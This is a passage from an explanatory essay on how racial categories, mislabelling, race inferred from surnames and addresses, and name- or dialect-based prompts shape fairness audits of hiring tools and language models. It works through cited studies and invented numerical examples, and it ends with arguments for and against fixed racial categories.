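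The formula works only if mislabelled people are typical of the group they really belong to. It would have predicted an impact ratio of 0.79 after the 100 people moved from Hispanic to White, because it assumes that the tool had selected 38 of them. When the tool had selected 50 or 26, the actual ratios were 0.68 and 0.90 respectively. Random errors always shrink a gap as long as the two shares add to less than 1, but errors related to success can shrink or widen it.

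### What the true group can mean

The derivation assumes that everyone has a true group, which is a problem if other people assign race. Benthall and Haynes argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that racial statistics have no stable "ground truth", because race describes a person's place in society rather than an inherent property. The economists Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) agree in *Imputing Race* that there is no single correct way to code race. They use people's own answers as their benchmark, partly because those answers, unlike observers' records, do not vary from one observer to another. In research they cite, mortgage lenders were more likely to record a race that differed from the applicant's own answer when lender and applicant belonged to different groups.

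The formula needs only two sets of labels and an assumption about which set the decisions follow, so it does not require a true race. Suppose recruiters, not software, make the decisions in the invented example. They select 50% of the people they take to be White and 38% of the people they take to be Hispanic, whatever those people ticked on the form. If 50 people in each group look to the recruiters like members of the other, an audit based on the form will find a gap of 9.5 points instead of 12, even though nobody has made a mistake. For this audit, the "true" group is the one the recruiters perceived, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ measure how often their perceptions disagree with the form.

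If the auditor instead wants to know how past disadvantage affects today's applicants, the form may be the better standard and the recruiters' perceptions the noisy measure. When decisions depend partly on how people identify and partly on how others see them, neither set of labels satisfies the assumption, and the formula is only a rough guide.

The benchmark also affects how to read research on inferred race. Studies of voters usually count a guess as wrong when it differs from what the voter reported. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, a study of small-business loans, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that guesses based on surname and address made racial gaps in approval look 43% smaller than they were. Their benchmark, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), was race estimated from images.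 That may be a good standard for studying how a loan officer reacts to a face, but it measures a different kind of race from the one a voter reports.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Auditors of lenders and insurers often have to infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which turns a surname and an address into a probability for each race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of someone called Diaz in ZIP code 90403, for whom the probabilities are 81% for Hispanic and 13% for White.

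An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. Thresholding gives each person a single label if that label's probability is high enough, so Diaz counts as Hispanic with a cut-off of 80% but drops out of the audit with a cut-off of 90%. Weighting divides each person between groups, so Diaz counts as 0.81 of a Hispanic applicant and 0.13 of a White one.

In 2013 the US consumer finance regulator used inferred race in a case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million penalty. Critics produced evidence that inferring race exaggerated racial gaps, but nobody had explained why. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when it exaggerates a gap and when it understates one.

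Chen and colleagues' examples use a town with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. In the richer neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to Group A and 30 to Group B, and in the poorer one the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where people live, so thresholding labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B. Weighting counts each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and the reverse in the poorer one. The first two lending policies in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are variations on them.

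| Who gets a loan | True gap (A minus B) | Gap with thresholding | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer neighbourhood, nobody in the poorer | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Richer: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poorer: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Richer: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poorer: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |
| 60% of A and 40% of B in both neighbourhoods | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

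Under the first policy, loans depend only on address. Thresholding moves the 30 successful B applicants into Group A and the 30 unsuccessful A applicants into Group B, which raises the measured gap from 40 points to 100. The labelling errors correlate with loan outcomes because address determines both the label and the loan. Weighting gives the correct gap here, since A and B applicants from the same neighbourhood have the same chance of a loan.

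Weighting gives neighbours of different races the same average result, so it misestimates the gap when the lender treats them differently. It overstates A's overall advantage if the lender favours B within each neighbourhood, as in the second row, and understates it if the lender favours A. In the last row, address has no effect on loans and the mislabelling formula applies. Thresholding gets 30% of each labelled group wrong, so the gap shrinks to 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its true size, from 20 points to 8.

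Chen and colleagues checked their analysis against about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had to report applicants' race. Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in areas where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the third row.

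The size of the thresholding error depended heavily on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and generally increased the overstatement. The public data contained no surnames, so the researchers inferred race from address alone. Surnames would have improved many of the labels and might have reduced the errors.

### What later studies found

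Later research has confirmed that inferred race can distort a gap in either direction. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, tested weighting on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between White and Black voters, but weighting put the difference at 24.1 points. The researchers devised a correction that attributes differences in party registration between surnames in the same area to race, which gave 48.5 points. The correction assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race and place, which would be false if a recruiter discriminated by name.

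In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, which make it possible to test the mislabelling formula. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then inferred each voter's race from name and address. Leaving other groups aside, 11% of the people labelled White had described themselves as Black, and 23% of those labelled Black had described themselves as White. Under the formula, these error rates should shrink the gap in premiums to about 0.66 of its size.

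Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters, so the predicted gap under inferred race is $1.76. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their self-reported race and then sorted the voters by inferred race. The gap was $1.71, close to the prediction. But when they used the premiums for each voter's own ZIP code, age and sex, the gap rose to $3.42. Both premiums and labelling errors depended on where people lived, as in the first row of the neighbourhood table. An auditor who assumed that wrong labels always hide discrimination would have expected the true gap to be larger than $3.42, but it was $2.66.

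These premiums were averages for a standard driver, not what each voter paid, so the study does not show how much insurers charge Black drivers. It does show that, to correct a gap, an auditor needs to know both how many labels are wrong and whether the mislabeled people had unusual outcomes.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race to compare seven methods of inferring race. They measured racial differences in whether owners borrowed from an online financial technology company. A method that added first names to surnames and addresses overstated the difference between Hispanic and White owners by more than 40%, and one that used only names understated it by about 30%. Three methods reversed the direction of the difference between Hispanic and Asian owners.

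The correction from McCartan's team came close to the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic owners but was less accurate in comparisons involving Asian owners. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute this to the breadth of the Asian category. An Asian surname often indicates a country of origin, and people from different countries have different economic circumstances, so the surname is related to the outcome even among people with the same racial label. The broad categories that hide differences between patients in Boston can also make corrections for missing labels less accurate.

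A method for inferring race can be accurate overall and still misclassify most of a small group. *STRATA* (2025) cites an earlier test on Florida voters in which predictions from surname and address were right for 85% of people but wrong for 99% of those in the "Other" category. An auditor using those labels could report results for White, Black and Hispanic people but almost nothing about anyone else.

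### When a surname changes what it signals

Marriage can change a signal of race, the surname, without changing the person's own identity. Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so an auditor who relies on names may classify a Hispanic woman who marries a Mr Smith as White. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect using more than 38 million voters in six southern states. Predictions from names and addresses were correct for 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men, and for 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men.

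Records from North Carolina include some women's earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and now shared it with a man of another race in the same household, the current surname gave the right label for 10.9% and the earlier surname for 50.6%. When the man was also Hispanic, the earlier surname worked no better than the current one. So the new surname, rather than some other trait of the women who changed it, accounts for much of the error.

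These mistakes do not cancel out, because the women affected differ politically from others of their own race, so using inferred race nearly doubled the estimated gap in party preference between Asian men and women. Dasanaike shows that the bias depends on how many women have such surnames, how much the surname lowers the chance of a correct label, and how much these women differ from the rest of their group. If any of these is zero, this source of bias disappears.

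In the invented audit, suppose 20 of the 400 Hispanic applicants take the surname of a White husband, and the tool, which ignores names, selects ten of them. If applicants report their own race, the ratio stays at 0.76. An auditor who infers race from surnames would count the women as White, leaving 142 of 380 Hispanic applicants selected against 310 of 620 White applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The effect is small because few people changed their names, and the same number of changes would matter more in a smaller group. If the tool does read surnames and begins to favour the women's new ones, an audit based on self-reported race would count the extra selections as Hispanic, while one based on surnames would count them as White.

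### The metric and the four kinds of change

Whether a metric shows a change thus depends on where the change occurs and how the auditor obtained the labels. The ratios in the table come from the invented audit, where the starting ratio is 0.76.

| Kind of change | Invented case | What the metric does |
|---|---|---|
| Change of list | 60 Middle Eastern applicants get a category of their own | Misses their low selection rate under the old list and registers it under the new one (0.57); the Hispanic ratio also falls, to 0.73 |
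| Change of membership | 100 applicants move from Hispanic to White | Misreads the move as a change in treatment, for the worse (0.68) or for the better (0.90) |
| Change of signal | 20 Hispanic women take a White husband's surname | With self-reported race, registers only a change in the tool's decisions; with race inferred from surnames, misreads the new names as a change of membership (0.75) |
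| Change of meaning | The tool becomes harsher towards Hispanic applicants | Registers the change (0.60) but not its cause; misses any change in a group's standing that leaves the measured rates alone |

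## Racial signals in audits of language models

Auditors of hiring software have real applicants, each with a recorded or inferred race, while auditors of language models often have only text. To test whether a chatbot treats Black and White users differently, researchers write prompts that differ only in a racial signal, such as a name, and compare the answers. The test includes no real people who could later report a different race, so movement between categories does not affect it. Changing the signal does affect it, because the test works only if the model links the signal to the race the researchers had in mind.

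### How race gets into a prompt

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) puts several kinds of signal into the same questions. In one, a user reports "unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to see a doctor. The first four rows of the table show how a researcher can turn this question into a pair of prompts. The last row comes from an older type of test described in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

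| Signal | What the researcher does | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Adds a note with the user's first name | "User name is Tyrone" / "User name is Jake" |
| Stated identity | Adds a note with the user's race | "User is a Black male" / "User is a White male" |
| Dialect | Rewrites the question in African American English | "I done had unexplained weight loss" / "I have had unexplained weight loss" |
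| Earlier conversation | Puts a past chat before the question | A Black man's chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power / a White man's chat |
| Group term | Swaps one word in a fixed sentence | "The Black man was aggressive" / "The White man was aggressive" |

Tonneau and colleagues chose names using datasets that show how strongly each first name is associated with each race. They kept the 50 names most strongly linked to each combination of race and sex. They had a small OpenAI model rewrite the questions in the dialect and a native speaker check the results. Only the earlier conversations came from real people whose race was on record. In group-term tests, researchers typically compare the probability the model assigns to each version of the sentence.

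Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured how much each racial signal changed a model's answer compared with a prompt that had no signal, then checked whether different signals of the same race changed the same answers in the same direction. The average correlation was 0.84 between names and stated identities, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some signals and less favourable answers with others. An auditor who uses only one kind of signal may therefore reach the opposite conclusion from an auditor who uses another.

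### Two library audits with six racial groups

Two audits of chatbots that answer library users' questions use unusually long lists of categories. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open ones. They used six categories: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, Two or More Races, and Hispanic.

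For each email to the library, a program picked a race and a sex, then drew a first name, without regard to race, from US birth records for 1880 to 2014. It drew the surname from a 2010 census file that gives the racial make-up of each surname. About 95% of people with the surname Wang are Asian and 2.6% are White, so the program would occasionally use "Wang" for a White patron. In one email, "Malik Robinson" asks how Louisiana State University's sports teams came to be called the Tigers.

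The researchers collected about 2,500 replies from most of the models and trained three simple classifiers to guess each patron's race from the words in the reply. If a model answered everyone alike, a classifier would be right one time in six, or 16.7%. The only significant result was 18.6%, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and no single word accounted for it.

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, applied the method to the three open models and added questions typical of a public library, such as how to upload a CV. None of their 18 tests for race was significant. For Llama's replies to academic questions, the classifier's margin over chance fell from 1.9 percentage points to 0.5. Each model's academic replies have the same average length in both papers, so Wang, Clark and Peña probably reanalysed the earlier replies using a shorter list of words. If so, the margin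 shrank even though neither the model nor the names had changed.

Both audits took their categories from official US statistics. The list has no Middle Eastern category, and it groups Asians with Pacific Islanders, although the federal standard separated them in 1997. The first names cover 135 years of births, so an undergraduate in the test may have a name that was popular in 1920.

A bigger problem is that the emails signal race weakly. Only the surname varies by race, and many Black Americans share surnames with White Americans. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that only nine of the 1,000 most common US surnames belonged mostly to Black people. A surname can hardly signal "Two or More Races". If a model cannot infer which patrons are Black, equal answers provide little evidence of how it treats people whose emails clearly identify them as Black.

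Field experiments with human employers have had the same difficulty. Gaddis describes three that sent fictitious job applications in many of the same cities at about the same time, but used different names and had quite different findings about discrimination. The one that combined ordinary or "White" first names with Black surnames found no discrimination. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the names may not fully explain the different findings.

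### Stated identity and emotional tone

Researchers can state a person's race outright instead of relying on names that signal it only weakly. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) did this in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, an October 2026 audit of four small models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They told each model to pretend to be a 25- or 60-year-old White, Black or Asian man or woman. The model then read a news headline and described that person's reaction on six scales, such as happy, neutral or unhappy.

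The researchers used 300 true and 300 false headlines, each with and without a label stating whether it was true. They ran every prompt six times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and kept an answer only if at least four of the six runs gave it. They reported the gaps in reactions as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a number below 1 means more negative reactions for the Black character.

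Of 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White characters, 82 showed more negative emotions for the Black character. The two exceptions came from Claude, which rated Black characters as happier and more protected than White ones when a headline was labelled false. The median odds ratio was 0.59 on headlines unrelated to race, immigration or policing. If a White character had a 50% chance of a more positive rating, an odds ratio of 0.59 would give a Black character a 37% chance (0.59 ÷ 1.59). The median was similar, 0.61, on headlines about those subjects, which counts against the idea that the models were only portraying Black characters as more concerned about racial news. Some of the largest gaps were for anger, where Nemotron's odds ratio was 0.09 for headlines labelled false.

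The researchers chose the three racial groups, since no form or dataset limits what a prompt can say. Their choice leaves out Hispanic people, the largest minority in the United States. The headlines date from 2023, but the racial signals are up to date because "Black", "White" and "Asian" are current terms. These terms will eventually become dated. The first federal employer form, in 1966, used "Negro" and "Oriental", and an audit that used those words today would partly measure how models respond to outdated and offensive language.

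Stating the race also changes what the test measures. AlDahoul and colleagues asked models to imitate Black people rather than help them. A model could portray Black characters as angrier and still give Black users the same advice as everyone else, so this audit does not contradict the library results.

### What readers infer from a name

Name-based tests for discrimination are much older than language models. In a field experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs. Applicants with names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than applicants with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Such experiments depend on employers recognising the race each name is meant to signal.

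Gaddis tested that assumption in 2014 and 2015 by asking 7,881 American online workers which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. He chose names from births in New York State between 1994 and 2012, which let him separate race from class. For example, the names DaQuan and Jabari were both given mostly to boys with Black mothers (about 92% of each group), but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'.

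| Education of mothers who chose the name | Readers who saw a Black name as Black | Readers who saw a White name as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

Readers tended to recognise a name as Black if less educated mothers had chosen it, and as White if more educated mothers had. Readers identified Black first names as Black 75% of the time without a surname, 82.5% with a Black surname and 66.5% with a White one.

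These differences can change an audit's result even when prejudice stays the same. Suppose an employer interviews 50% of applicants who seem White and 40% of those who seem Black, recognises every White name, and mistakes any Black name it does not recognise for a White one. If the audit used Black names from the least educated mothers, which are recognised 91.8% of the time, the measured gap would be 9.2 points (10 × 0.918). With names from the most educated mothers, recognised 59.5% of the time, it would be about 6 points. Class prejudice could change the gap further.

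Only a minority of Black Americans also have distinctively Black names. Of the Black children born in New York in those years, only 18.9% had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. An audit that relies on such names does not show how an employer would treat a Black applicant called Joshua or Ashley, names that both Black and White mothers often chose.

The reader's age made a smaller difference. People aged 25 to 49 had about 30% higher odds of recognising a Black name than people aged 18 to 24, while people over 50 did no better than the youngest group. Gaddis did not compare names from different decades, so his experiment does not show how a name's racial signal changes as the people who have it grow older.

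### Names from the 1970s

Bertrand and Mullainathan took their names from babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, according to *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), a study of names and search advertising. Those babies were between 24 and 30, a natural age for job applicants, when Bertrand and Mullainathan published their results in 2004. Later researchers kept using the names. Of the 89 field experiments Gaddis found that signalled race by name, 37.5% had reused this list or another popular one, and only 17.5% had first tested how people perceived the names.

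Audits of language models also reuse names from older experiments. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a test of housing recommendations, took all 36 of its first names from the 2004 experiment, whose names came from people born in the late 1970s, now around 50. Researchers can instead choose names that fit the age of the people they are studying. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a field experiment covering people who entered work in 2016 and 2017, used names that were similarly popular among people born from 1994 to 1996.

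The old names still signal race clearly. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) reused many of them and asked ten volunteers to judge the race signaled by 30 full names, and the volunteers identified the intended race every time. Ten people recruited by the researchers are not a representative sample, and surnames such as Washington and Jackson made the task easier, but four language models also identified the intended race for every name.

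But the names conveyed more than race. The volunteers thought the Black names suggested lower social status in 56% of ratings, and never thought so of the White names. One language model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status and another rated none of them that way, so two models' results could differ because of what they associate with class. The volunteers also took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings, so Morla and colleagues do not interpret their results for those names as effects of race. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn that names may signal citizenship and class, and offer names they have tested.

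A name's apparent age can also affect a model's choices. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open models complete sentences by choosing between two names, using names popular in the 1980s and the 2010s. Four of the five favoured the older names, and in those four, age had a larger effect than race. Some sentences, about a 45th birthday or a retirement account, suit an older person, so the result is weak evidence of a general preference, but it is still a reason to compare Black and White names from the same decade.

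### Newer models and older tests

Names and language models both change over time, so the date of a model's training text and the date of the names an auditor chooses both matter in an audit. The training text determines what the model can have learned about a name. The two dates can be far apart, since an auditor may test a new model with names from the 1970s or an old model with new names. Once training ends, the associations in the model's weights stay fixed, even if people begin to hear a name differently.

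In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with the same set of names, taken from the 2004 experiment and a later one. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs, identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name, and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the applicant with the White name for an interview in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

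None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. The two smallest of the nine effects would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to make models behave well explains the change.

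The names cannot explain the difference between older and newer models, because all 14 models were tested with names from the same lists. But newer models may handle these particular names more carefully without being fairer to Black applicants in general. "Lakisha" and "Jamal" appear in the title of a famous paper on discrimination and in many discussions of it, which were probably in the newer models' training data. A test with less famous names could show whether the newer models are fairer in general.

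Other recent name-based audits have also found small effects or none. Morla and colleagues tested models on hiring decisions and found that the significant differences were small and that names of White men scored lowest. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several such audits, including *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of that audit's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Having the models rank applications rather than rate them one at a time affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

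An inability to infer ethnicity from names is unlikely to explain these findings for the larger models. In Dasanaike (2026), *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, the best model inferred American voters' ethnicity from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy.

BBQ, one of two older tests that used different signals, was published in 2022 and asks questions about short scenes that often leave out the answer. In one such scene, a Black man and a White man wait for a landlord, and the model is asked which of them has not paid the rent. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and picking the Black man reflects a stereotype. BBQ's questions have been public for four years, so a newer model may have learned the expected answers. Morla and colleagues argue that a model can pass tests like this and still make unequal decisions, although their own experiment did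 not show that pattern.

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and co-authors found that language models, including GPT-4, made positive statements about African Americans but linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments. In a different test, Tonneau and colleagues, who include Hofmann, found that GPT-5.2 and two smaller models still responded differently to dialect than to names. Small gaps in recent name-based audits are therefore weak evidence of how a model treats someone who writes in African American English.

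### An experiment to measure ageing signals

No published study seems to have rerun a racial-bias test on the same models with only its names, terms or categories updated. Tonneau and colleagues came close when they compared three lists of names with little overlap. Names signalling the same race affected the models' answers almost identically across the lists, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99, so the lists may have agreed only because the models hardly responded to race. The lists also came from different sources rather than different generations, so the comparison could not show the effect of age.

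A proper rerun could build on Gao and colleagues' hiring test. Researchers would need a second list of names from people born around 2000 to 2004, who are now old enough to apply for entry-level jobs. For each race, they would match the old and new names on mothers' education and on how strongly birth records link each name to that race. They would then ask human readers and the models what race, class and age each name suggests.

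Next, they would run both lists through the same models, with the same jobs, CVs and instructions. The top row of the table gives Gao and colleagues' results in percentage points, where a positive number means the models favoured White names. The new experiment would fill in the bottom row.

| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing lists | +2.12 | −0.14 |
| Births around 2000 to 2004 | Unknown | Unknown |

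Two subtractions separate the effects:

effect of the model = gap in the newer model − gap in the older model, with the same names

effect of the names = gap with new names − gap with old names, in the same model

With the existing lists, the effect of the model is −0.14 − 2.12 = −2.26 points. If the new names produced similar gaps, auditors could keep using the old ones. But if GPT-5.4-mini favoured White applicants by 1.5 points with the new names, auditors using the old list would miss most of the remaining bias.

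A smaller gap would be harder to interpret. Models have had less chance to learn about adults with recent names, because those people have been adults for only a few years. If a model failed to recognise some of the new names as Black, the gap would shrink even if the model treated the names it did recognise the same as before. The researchers could estimate this effect from the models' answers about race, using the formula for wrong labels.

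The experiment would need a large sample. With 24,024 pairs, the margin of error on GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about 0.3 points. The difference between two such gaps would have a margin of about 0.3 × √2, or 0.4 points, so the experiment could detect a shift of half a point but not a tenth of a point. It would also need dozens of names for each group, because one unusual name could distort the results from a short list. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers would do better to include some that they can download and keep.

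The same design could measure the effect of a new racial category. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) already includes Arab or Middle Eastern names as one of five groups. The voter records that supplied its names had no such category, so the researchers used a text-analysis model to find the names most distinctive of each group. Auditors can use this method to test a group missing from official data, but the choice of names then depends on one model's associations, which other models may share.

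Unlike in an audit of real applicants, adding a Middle Eastern category to a name-based test does not change the results for White and Hispanic names if the White list had no Middle Eastern names.

Comparing more groups makes large gaps more likely by chance. Morla and colleagues show that if a model treats six groups identically and its scores vary randomly, following a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest group will on average be 2.25 times the gap between two runs of the same prompt. In an early draft, they mistook their ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias, but chance alone would produce that ratio with seven groups.

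## Whether a fixed category can track an unstable one

Someone who accepts Omi and Winant's theory might conclude that auditing by race cannot work. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Political struggle changes racial categories.
2. A fairness audit holds racial categories constant.
3. A measure that holds constant what varies in its object cannot track that object.

If all three are true, a fairness audit cannot track race. Benthall and Haynes come close to this argument in *Racial categories in machine learning*, where they infer from the instability of race that many systems using racial statistics are "both technically and politically problematic".

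Few people in this debate reject the first premise, but its importance depends on how fast categories change. A category that takes 30 years to change causes little trouble for an annual hiring audit. Benthall and Haynes themselves write that American categories have changed "albeit slowly". Wang contrasts race, which "usually does not change but is contextual", with age, which changes predictably, and gender, which changes unpredictably.

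The second premise is only partly true. An auditor fixes the list of categories in advance, but if every new applicant gives a new answer to the race question, who belongs to each category can still change. The auditor also doesn't fix how the system treats those people, since the audit measures that.

The third premise is false as it stands. A thermometer has a fixed scale and still follows a changing temperature. It cannot register a change in the size of a degree, because it reports everything in degrees. The premise should be that a measure cannot register changes in whatever it holds constant. With that correction, it follows that an audit will miss changes to its own category list, and will misread changes in membership or signal if its labels or names are old. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to track.

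### Three meanings of "track"

| Meaning | What the audit has to do | A question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | Compare groups accurately at one date | Does this tool select Black applicants less often than White applicants this year? |
| Comparable series | Give results for different dates that change only when treatment changes | Has the gap narrowed since 2020? |
| Detection of a new group | Reveal a group that people have begun to treat as a race but that the list does not name | Does the tool disadvantage people who have no box to tick? |

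An auditor can correctly measure a racial category even if that category will look different in 20 years. Benthall and Haynes describe a racial label as "a particular event at a time, place, and context". A label assigned once is enough for a single measurement, provided that it suits the decision the auditor is studying.

People can disagree about a racial category even at one point in time. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Neda Maghbouleh on American citizenship cases before 1952, when Congress removed race from naturalisation law. In those cases, people used Iranians as a "racial hinge", citing them both for and against others' claims to whiteness. A hiring auditor needs to know whether a recruiter rejected the applicants he took to be Middle Eastern more often than others, and the answer does not depend on how judges or census officials classify Iranians.

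Bernstein (2024), a law professor who wants the US government to classify people by race far less, objects in *Racial “Box-Checking” and the Administrative State* that the official categories combine people who have little in common. The new "Middle Eastern or North African" category covers about 3.5 million Arab Americans. Roughly half descend from mostly Christian immigrants of the early twentieth century, and the other half are mostly Muslim immigrants who have arrived since the 1970s. The category also includes Iranians, Israelis and Chaldeans, and Bernstein expects some Armenian and Afghan Americans to tick the box regardless of the official definition.

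In a discrimination audit, whether decision-makers treat the members of a group alike matters more than whether the members resemble each other. A recruiter who avoids Middle Eastern names, for example, may be unable to tell a Chaldean Catholic from a Sunni Muslim. Such differences within the group would be a serious objection to using the category in a study of religion or income.

Bernstein has a better case on comparable series. He argues that researchers who compare Black Americans in 1970 and 2020 are comparing different populations. Very few Black Americans in 1970 were recent immigrants, but immigrants and their children now make up more than 20% of the category. On average they have more education and higher incomes than Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States. Suppose the descendants earned 60% of the White average in both years, and the newer families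 earned 80%. The average for the whole category would rise from about 60% to 64% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80), so a tenth of the gap would seem to have closed even though neither group had gained relative to the White average.

The same mixture can mislead an audit of university admissions. Bernstein cites a 2007 study that found that first- and second-generation immigrants made up over 40% of Black students at Ivy League colleges but only 13% of the Black population. If Black students overall had been as common at those colleges as in the population, an auditor who looked only at the Black total would have reported equality, even though Black Americans from longer-established families would have held at most 69% of their proportional share of places (60 ÷ 87).

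Some comparisons over time remain valid even though the population has changed. When an audit measures whether landlords turn away anyone who looks Black, a Nigerian immigrant's son and a descendant of people enslaved in Georgia both belong in the category, so the results remain comparable. An audit of how far the country has repaired the damage of slavery has to count them separately. An auditor who wants a trend has to say which of these it measures.

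The argument against fixed categories succeeds when the aim is to detect a new group, because an audit cannot calculate an impact ratio for people who have no category. A residual category can at least signal that the list no longer fits, though it cannot show how employers treat the people who reject the other options. Michigan Public reports that the growing number of Latinos who chose "Some other race" was the main reason federal officials combined the race and ethnicity questions, because the imprecise data made anti-discrimination law harder to enforce. New York City's list for hiring audits has no "other" category, so its auditors do not get even that signal.

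Software companies can also create their own groups. Benthall and Haynes describe a Facebook feature that let advertisers target Americans by "ethnic affinity", using African American, Hispanic and Asian American groups. Facebook assigned users to these groups based on the pages and posts they engaged with, without asking their race. ProPublica discovered that housing advertisers could use the feature to exclude these groups, and Facebook withdrew it. Facebook argued that affinity was not the same as race, which is true, since a White user who followed mostly Black musicians might have been assigned to the African American group. An audit by self-reported race would therefore have compared different groups of people from the ones advertisers could exclude.

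*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, takes this possibility further by arguing that the people who build and use algorithms can construct "new and salient classes of individuals" from their digital traces and give them unequal access to resources. No list of races will include such a class if nobody has named it. It is debatable whether the class would amount to a race, since its members might never learn that they belonged to it, whereas people inhabit the racial categories Omi and Winant describe.

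### The case for fixed categories

A defender of fixed categories can accept that race is unstable. If auditors revised their groups every year to match the latest identities, no two audits would be comparable, and a company could attribute any bad result to the revision. A fixed measure is also sometimes the only way to find out that a changing one is misleading. For example, researchers could tell that most of the apparent boom in the multiracial population in 2020 came from the Census Bureau's new procedure because another government survey had kept its questions the same.

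Lawyers need named groups too. Wang generally wants auditors to fit their groups to the context, but says that testing a model for illegal discrimination requires a limited number of analyses using legally protected categories. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that it relies on census data to investigate complaints about political access and to bring and win voting rights cases. Without a count of Latino voters in a district, its lawyers would struggle to show that an electoral map weakened those voters' influence.

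This argument supports naming groups more strongly than it supports keeping the same names. Federal employment law forbids discrimination because of race without listing the races. A claimant has to identify the group that an employer treated badly, but it need not be one of the categories the government chose in 1977. If many Latinos no longer recognise themselves in those categories, keeping them can make the law harder to use.

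The best reason to keep an old category is that people still act on it. Benthall and Haynes cite work by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues on Black and White children who grew up in two-parent families with similar income, education and wealth, lived on the same block and attended the same school. The Black children were still less likely to move up the income ladder as adults and more likely to move down it. Differences between Black and White men accounted for the entire gap. The study's crude racial categories revealed a disparity that many finer facts about the children's families could not explain. A fixed racial category may still need to be combined with another variable, in this case sex, because averaging men and women together would have hidden that the gap was only among men.

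### A price index and its basket

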